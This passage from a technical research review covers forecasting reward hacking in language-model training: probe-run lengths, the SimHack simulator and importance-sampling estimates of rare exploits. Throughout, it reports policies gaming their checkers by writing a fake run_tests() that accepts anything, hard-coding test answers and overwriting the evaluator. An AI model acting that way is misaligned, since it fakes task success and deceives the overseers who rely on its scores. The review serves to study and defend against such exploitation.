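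Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was similar. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models pick up simple features such as length more strongly. A small policy might therefore exaggerate a length bias and miss an exploit that takes more skill.

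Early training can also show signs of later exploitation before it becomes common. Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation in the first 60 steps of their runs, but the odds ratios from those steps roughly predicted the order in which exploitation later began. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained policies of up to 32 billion parameters on coding problems whose tests had three built-in loopholes. They showed saved copies of each policy a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers for signs that the policy could recognise and exploit the loopholes. The scores predicted when cheating would become established and how common it would be, even when they came from copies that still rarely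 cheated.

The method may be less useful when nobody knows the judge's loopholes, because scoring requires recognising a correct description of one. But it measures something standard output metrics would miss. In the training run that Beigi and colleagues describe, the share of programs that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A 60-step probe run that tracked only true quality would have ended before the decline.

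### How long a probe run has to be

Published onsets vary so much that no single length is enough:

| Experiment | Onset | Reached within 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, prompted judges | Steps 13–49 (typical for each pair) | All 12 pairs |
| Lyu and colleagues, two seeded patterns | Steps 40–60 | All 6 runs |
| Wang and colleagues, planted biases | Steps 68–478 | None of 6 |
| Huang and colleagues, tuned verifier | About steps 200–450 | None of 3 |

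Lyu and colleagues require two consecutive checks above the threshold, so a run that stopped at step 60 would have confirmed exploitation in only four of their six cases. With Wang and colleagues' planted biases, a 100-step run would have reached two of the six onsets, and a 300-step run would have reached three. A run would need 478 steps to reach all six, which is longer than any full run by Wang or by Lyu and colleagues.

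Steps also vary in size between studies. Each step had 64 responses in Wang's experiments, 256 in Lyu and colleagues' and 8,192 in Huang and colleagues', so by step 60 the policies had written about 4,000, 15,000 and 490,000 responses respectively.

If the developer can estimate exposure, the timing rule from Lyu and colleagues gives a rough minimum run length. Onset came at about 280 steps divided by exposure, so a 60-step run should catch exploits that earn at least 4.7 rewards per step at the start. An exploit with an exposure of 1.92, the lowest at which any pattern spread in their core runs, would take about 146 steps. A cautious developer would allow about 270 steps, given the width of their forecast windows.

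Before seeding, the policy's exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every worthless answer, and at that level the rule gives more than 9,000 steps. This figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows that a short run on an ordinary policy tests for common exploits and provides little evidence about rare ones.

More precise measurement can shorten the wait. A feature that has risen from 1% to 2% of responses is still far below most onset thresholds, but sampling about 2,300 responses at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Training produces many responses anyway, and in Zhang's experiments these revealed leaks that the static audit had missed. A larger static sample might have found them too, so not everything a probe run finds is an effect of optimization. Indirect methods can estimate the rates of rarer behaviour, but EleutherAI found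 that they underestimated absolute exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training.

### False reassurance

A probe run that shows no exploitation may have missed it by chance. Zhou repeated self-play with Gemma-3-12B using five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy, but in the other two the acceptance rate did not rise. If exploitation has a 60% chance of appearing in each run, a single probe misses it 40% of the time and three probes all miss it about 6% of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, which suggests similar odds.

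Timing also varies between seeds. When Wang used the stricter onset threshold of 0.5, three of the larger policy's four runs against Qwen2.5-7B reached it at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth did not reach it within 150 steps.

Exploitation can also become less common before it becomes widespread. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Early attempts failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. One policy ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving only 1.2% of the tasks. A short training run that ended while attempts were declining would have made the evaluator look safe.

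The choice of prompts can hide exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, so a developer who tested only easy prompts to get quick results would have missed every case. Testing only hard prompts could overstate exploitation if the real training set is mostly easy. It is safest to sample from the planned training set, and to test hard prompts separately if training will move on to them later.

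Raising the learning rate to save steps is risky for a similar reason. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, a higher learning rate changed how far a shared error spread as well as how quickly. Deng and colleagues also found that exploitation is sensitive to several parts of the training recipe, so a probe run with different settings may not show what the full run will exploit.

Even if an early warning correctly identifies a flaw, the policy may end up exploiting a different one. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, another flaw had replaced the first by step 300.

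### What a probe run costs

A 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours on one GPU on average, so 60 steps would take about an hour. Their audit of the policy's propensities used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number used in a full run, while a 60-step probe uses 20%. Wang's whole study, with 46 training runs, took about 67 GPU-hours. These models are small, and the compute needed rises steeply with model size. Open-ended tasks also need trustworthy gold labels for the optimized responses, which may cost more than the training.

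Best-of-N requires few responses when N is small. Sampling 16 responses to each of 100 prompts produces only 1,600, and developers can reuse them to test other judges, as Zhou did. At N = 1,000, the same prompts need 100,000 responses, more than the 76,800 in a complete training run by Lyu and colleagues. For policies this small, full training takes fewer responses than imitating it by heavy selection. Huang and colleagues' policy generated millions of responses, so best-of-1,000 would need only a small fraction as many as a run of that size.

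A developer with a budget of 300 training steps can make five 60-step runs or one 300-step run. The five short runs guard against an unlucky seed but miss any exploitation that starts after step 60. The long run would have caught three of the six exploited biases that Wang and colleagues reported, but not the fourth, which the policy began exploiting at step 301.

### The link still to test

The individual parts of the proposal have some support. Best-of-N selection can expose a judge that rewards wrong answers. Early onset was associated with deeper exploitation in Wang's experiments, and the ranking of four judges was similar across policies of different sizes. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a short pilot run, combined with an audit, helped identify the kind of failure to expect.

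None of these studies tested the full procedure as a forecast. That would mean making probe runs on several judges, tracking a fixed list of features, recording a prediction of which feature will grow most, and then training separate policies for the full length. Lamparth and colleagues proved that responses from the ideal trained policies are enough to classify a correction, but their theorem doesn't cover best-of-16 or a 60-step run. Their GRPO experiment used a single starting policy, so the value of adding a second policy from another lineage is also untested. The case for adding one rests on their theorem and on the mismatches that Malik and colleagues observed.

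## Forecasts from simulated training and estimates of rare behaviour

A probe run tests one judge with one set of training settings, so a developer choosing among twenty settings would need twenty probes. A probe is also unlikely to reveal an exploit that the starting policy almost never produces. One alternative is to simulate training from the records of a few small runs. Another is to estimate how often a policy produces responses too rare to count. Researchers have tested both on programming tasks whose checkers contain known loopholes. In these tasks, a second, sound set of tests can label every response. No program can do this for most tasks that need a learned judge (a reward model or other language model).

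### How SimHack works

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to forecast onset, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's responses are exploits. They recorded 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting policy, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. In total, the runs produced over 19 million responses and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

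All the runs used programming problems from the website LeetCode. In 305 runs, which drew on 992 problems, the prompt named the function that would check the solution, `run_tests()`, but didn't include its code. A policy could write its own `run_tests()` that accepted anything, and this earned the same reward as passing the real tests. In the other 20 runs, the loophole was that the check used only the examples in the prompt, so a policy could write a program that returned the expected answers for those examples.

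SimHack contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a response is correct, an exploit or something else. The starting values come from responses sampled before training, 1,024 to each problem for the `run_tests()` loophole and 256 for the other. Each simulated training step then has three parts:

1. Take the next problems in the recipe's order, and use the stored probabilities to draw the planned number of responses to each.
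2. Calculate the advantage of each response as GRPO would, by comparing its reward with the others in its group.
3. Use the advantages to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch.

The update works on log-odds. For an exploit on problem $i$ at step $t$,

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{other}}} = z_i + \Delta_{i,t}$$

where $z_i$ is the starting value and $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the total effect of training so far. Correct responses have their own $z$ and $\Delta$. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

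$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The term $b_t$ is the new contribution from the current batch, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes training has already made.

Suppose 20% of responses to a problem are correct, 1% are exploits and 79% are something else. If training raises the exploit's $\Delta$ to 3 and leaves the other $\Delta$ at zero, exploits make up 17% of responses. If the exploit's $\Delta$ reaches 6, they make up 80%.

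Rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. With 992 problems and two behaviours, there are nearly four million possible links, too many to estimate one by one. SimHack instead uses two short lists of numbers for each behaviour on each problem, one for how strongly it influences others and one for how strongly others influence it. The strength of a link is the product of the first list for the influencing behaviour and the second list for the influenced one. Deng and colleagues fitted the lists so that the simulator's probabilities matched the responses in the reference runs as closely as possible.

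Because the draws are random, repeated simulations of one recipe give a range of onsets, as repeated real runs do.

### Forecasts for eight recipes

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the median onset for eight recipes with the larger policy, using 100 simulations of each. They also trained ten real policies with each recipe and used none of them to fit the simulator.

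As a comparison, they repeatedly split the ten real runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The table shows the average error of both methods:

| Recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second version | 14% | 28% |
| Most-exploited problems first | 8% | 27% |
| Most-exploited problems last | 18% | 45% |
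| Easiest problems first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 responses per problem instead of 16 | 19% | 40% |
| 64 responses per problem instead of 16 | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that no policy reached onset, since Deng and colleagues record such runs at the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

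Real runs were poor predictors here because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe. That variation also limits how well any forecast can score. A forecast equal to the average of all ten runs would still have about half the error of the five-run estimate, because the two groups fall on opposite sides of that average. SimHack's error is already about that low, so this test could hardly detect a better forecast.

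A cautious developer may care more about the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has reached onset. SimHack had almost no advantage there, with an average loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the real runs. The real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger policy takes about 49. Simulations take almost no compute, so if sampling to estimate the starting probabilities is excluded, the method uses less compute than training the larger policy once a developer compares at least three recipes. Estimating those probabilities took about a million responses from the larger policy, roughly 20 times as many as it generates in an average training run. Sampling takes less compute per response than training, and one sample serves every recipe with the same starting policy. Deng and colleagues do not report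 how much compute the sampling took or whether a smaller sample would have been enough.

More general forecasting has been less successful at predicting failure. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and several curve-fitting methods the first 20% of real training runs of many kinds. The best language models predicted reward curves better than curve fitting did, but no method reliably recognised runs that would later fail. SimHack has a much narrower task, forecasting a known exploit on problems that its reference runs already cover.

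### Choosing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of training problems. They designed orders that they hoped would delay exploitation, picked four that did well in simulation, and then trained real policies with them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most-exploited first, and most-exploited last. Before onset, the policies trained with the selected orders also wrote correct programs without exploits more often, a relative gain of 4.7%.

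Across all eight orders, simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulator that separated the four selected orders from the four ordinary ones, but ranked the orders within each group at random, would average about 0.76. Deng and colleagues also report no real runs for the designs they rejected, so some of the delay may be due to their own ideas about ordering rather than to using the simulator to choose among them.

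Putting easy problems first is common practice, but it led to earlier exploitation than many of the alternatives. They suggest this may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct responses compete with the exploits. This would fit the runs by Lyu and colleagues, in which policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

### When a higher starting rate goes with a later onset

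Deng and colleagues found that a policy that exploited the checker more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that did so less often. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that patterns with higher exposure, which depends partly on how often the starting policy writes them, were exploited sooner.

The two results concern different questions. Lyu and colleagues ranked flaws within a run, where the policy, problems and learning rate were the same for every flaw. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, in which any of these could differ.

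Suppose one policy starts with exploits in 2% of its responses, and the odds of an exploit grow by 3% per step. It reaches 50% after about 132 steps. A policy that starts at 0.5%, but whose odds grow by 8% per step, reaches 50% after about 69 steps. Growth rates differ less within one run, so the starting rate matters more there. The definition of onset also matters, because a threshold of half of all responses gives differences in growth more time to take effect than the rise of 5 percentage points that Lyu and colleagues used.

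All eight recipes in the main test started from the same policy, so its initial exploitation rate could not have ranked them. Exposure would have done slightly better, because it doubles when the policy writes twice as many responses per problem, and Deng and colleagues found that more responses could make exploitation start earlier. But exposure doesn't include the learning rate or the order of the problems.

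In Prime Intellect's experiments with rewarded words, each doubling of the starting rate brought the halfway point forward by only 3 to 5 steps for words that started in more than about 1% of responses. By contrast, changing only how the visible requirements counted could double the delay for "silver".

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition that separates the starting rate from the rest of the training dynamics. They assume exact updates and a verifier that accepts every correct response. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. This share grows when

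$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) \cdot (\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Each $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make one group of responses more probable. The groups are accepted errors ($H$), correct responses ($G$) and rejected responses ($N$). The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses, and it is negative if this learning has the opposite effect. The second term rises with $q$, so a high starting rate favours growth, but a negative first term can outweigh it.

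Starting rates can also mislead within a single run. When the checker used only the examples in the prompt, faulty programs that happened to pass were at first more common than programs with hard-coded answers. Both earned full reward, so exposure would have favoured the faulty programs, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A policy can hard-code answers on any problem, while a bug is usually specific to one. This fits Li, Pandey and Chen's proposal that errors spread when many prompts share them. All of Lyu and colleagues' patterns could work on any problem, so their experiments could not show this effect.

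### Importance sampling

Even 1,024 responses per problem will usually miss an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses. *Importance sampling* can estimate such a rate by sampling responses from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the exploit more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

EleutherAI used a version of this in *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026). The proposal writes only the opening words of the reasoning, and the model under study writes the rest. For $m$ attempts at one problem, the estimated exploit rate is

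$$\hat{p}(E) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} E(x_i)\, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the opening, $x_i$ is the completion, and $E(x_i)$ is 1 if the completion is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability $p(y_i)$ under the model being studied and $q(y_i)$ under the proposal.

Suppose the model writes a certain opening once in a million responses and then exploits the checker half the time. Ordinary sampling would need about two million responses to find one exploit. If the proposal produces that opening 10% of the time, 100 attempts should yield about five exploits. Each has a weight of one in 100,000, so the estimate is 5/100 × 1/100,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

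The estimate is right on average if the proposal can write every opening that the model can. But the model may reach exploits through openings that the proposal almost never writes. Most estimates will then be far too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single sample has an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

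### A donor for the opening words

To get suitable openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on coding questions paired directly with exploits, with no reasoning in between. When this *donor model* reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led towards an exploit. The reasoning still resembled the original model's because the fine-tuning had not trained it.

Five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model being studied and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings from a donor in another model family led to exploits almost as often but had a much lower average log-probability, −44.5. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits only 0.5% of the time.

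The model under study was GPT-OSS-20B. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on one set of exploit types, saved copies during training, and tested them on other types. Early in training, 64 ordinary attempts at each problem gave a direct measure of the exploit rate for comparison:

| Saved copy | Importance sampling estimate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
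| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between copies 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. They became roughly right only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then some exceeded 100%.

The early exploits explain the failure. At copy 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By copy 44, that share had fallen to 17%. Early on, the model seemed to be making honest attempts that happened to exploit the checker, while the donor's openings steered it towards deliberate exploits.

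Errors of this size would ruin a forecast based on exposure. If the judge accepts a pattern 90% of the time and the policy writes it in 1% of responses, Lyu and colleagues' timing rule puts the onset at about step 120. If the estimate of the policy's rate is a hundred times too low, the forecast moves to about step 12,000.

### Trends that predicted which exploits would emerge

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the earliest copies and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The AUC was 0.90 with the first copies alone and 1.00 with slightly more data, meaning that every type that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than every type that did not. The AUC was 0.82 with the donor from another family and 0.52 with Claude's openings.

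EleutherAI calls this result promising but inconclusive because the comparison was easy. The exploit emerged in six cases and failed to emerge in ten, but eight of those ten came from models that had not been trained on exploits. The task was therefore largely to recognise which model had received exploit training. Only the remaining two cases test whether the slope can separate exploit types within one model, and random scores would place both below the six in which the exploit emerged one time in 28.

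All the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. This allowed more experiments and gave smoother learning curves, and EleutherAI's earlier attempts at reinforcement learning had produced little exploitation. But fine-tuning shows the model complete exploits, whereas under reinforcement learning a policy has to find them. The donor also learned from examples of the same exploit types it was meant to detect, so the method can't be used to predict a type that nobody has thought of.

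Beigi and colleagues provide better evidence from reinforcement learning. They questioned saved policies about loopholes. Policies that scored high on these questions but exploited the tests less than 5% of the time were exploiting the tests 37% of the time 20 steps later. Policies that scored low but already exploited the tests 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%. Both methods need copies of the policy from partway through training, so neither can forecast exploitation before training begins.

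### More accurate estimates

Other researchers have improved importance sampling for harmful or unusual outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created the proposal distribution by shifting a model's internal activations towards unsafe responses. For probabilities around one in 10,000, their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights instead, and don't need examples of the rare output to start with. They tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could check. For token events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the work of creating the proposal distribution.

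Using importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare output is at least as hard as finding an example of it (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from more common outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce the behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and use it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Training could also expose a policy to a few unusually risky prompts that a small audit set lacks, but this method doesn't predict how training would change the policy.

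### Using these methods with learned judges

SimHack's update rule could work with any judge, but its labels would be hard to replace. Moya and colleagues proved that no one can tell from a complete record of training, with every response and verdict, which accepted responses are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were correct. So a developer would need gold labels for at least a sample of the responses in the reference runs, and for the starting policy's responses.

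The labels would also have to separate kinds of exploit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with only two groups, correct and wrong responses. In that model, wrong responses become rarer whenever the judge accepts them less often than correct ones. Huang and colleagues' tuned verifier met this condition on ordinary answers, but a policy still learned to exploit it with stray symbols. A simulator that averaged all wrong responses together could miss such an exploit. If it grouped them by kind of exploit, it could forecast which kind would spread, but only among those that had appeared in the reference runs. A new judge would probably need new reference runs, since Deng and colleagues did not test whether the fitted links carry over between checkers.

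Rare-event estimation needs less adaptation, because the event can be a high score from the judge. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines events as high scores and gives a reward model as an example of a scorer. Its method pauses generation at intervals, copies partial responses that seem to be heading for the event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. All the text comes from the original model, so the method needs no separate proposal distribution. The paper tests it on safety tasks such as toxic stories, not on judges used for training.

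A developer could use this method to look for responses that score far above anything in the audit set, then check a few against a gold label. This could reveal flaws like the one in the earlier example, where the policy writes a worthless response once in a million times before training and the judge overrates it by 0.8. The forecast would still depend heavily on the estimate of that initial rate. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the ideal trained policy would write the response 90% of the time. If the estimated rate were ten times too low, the forecast would be 47%, and if it were a thousand times too low, the forecast would be less than 1%.
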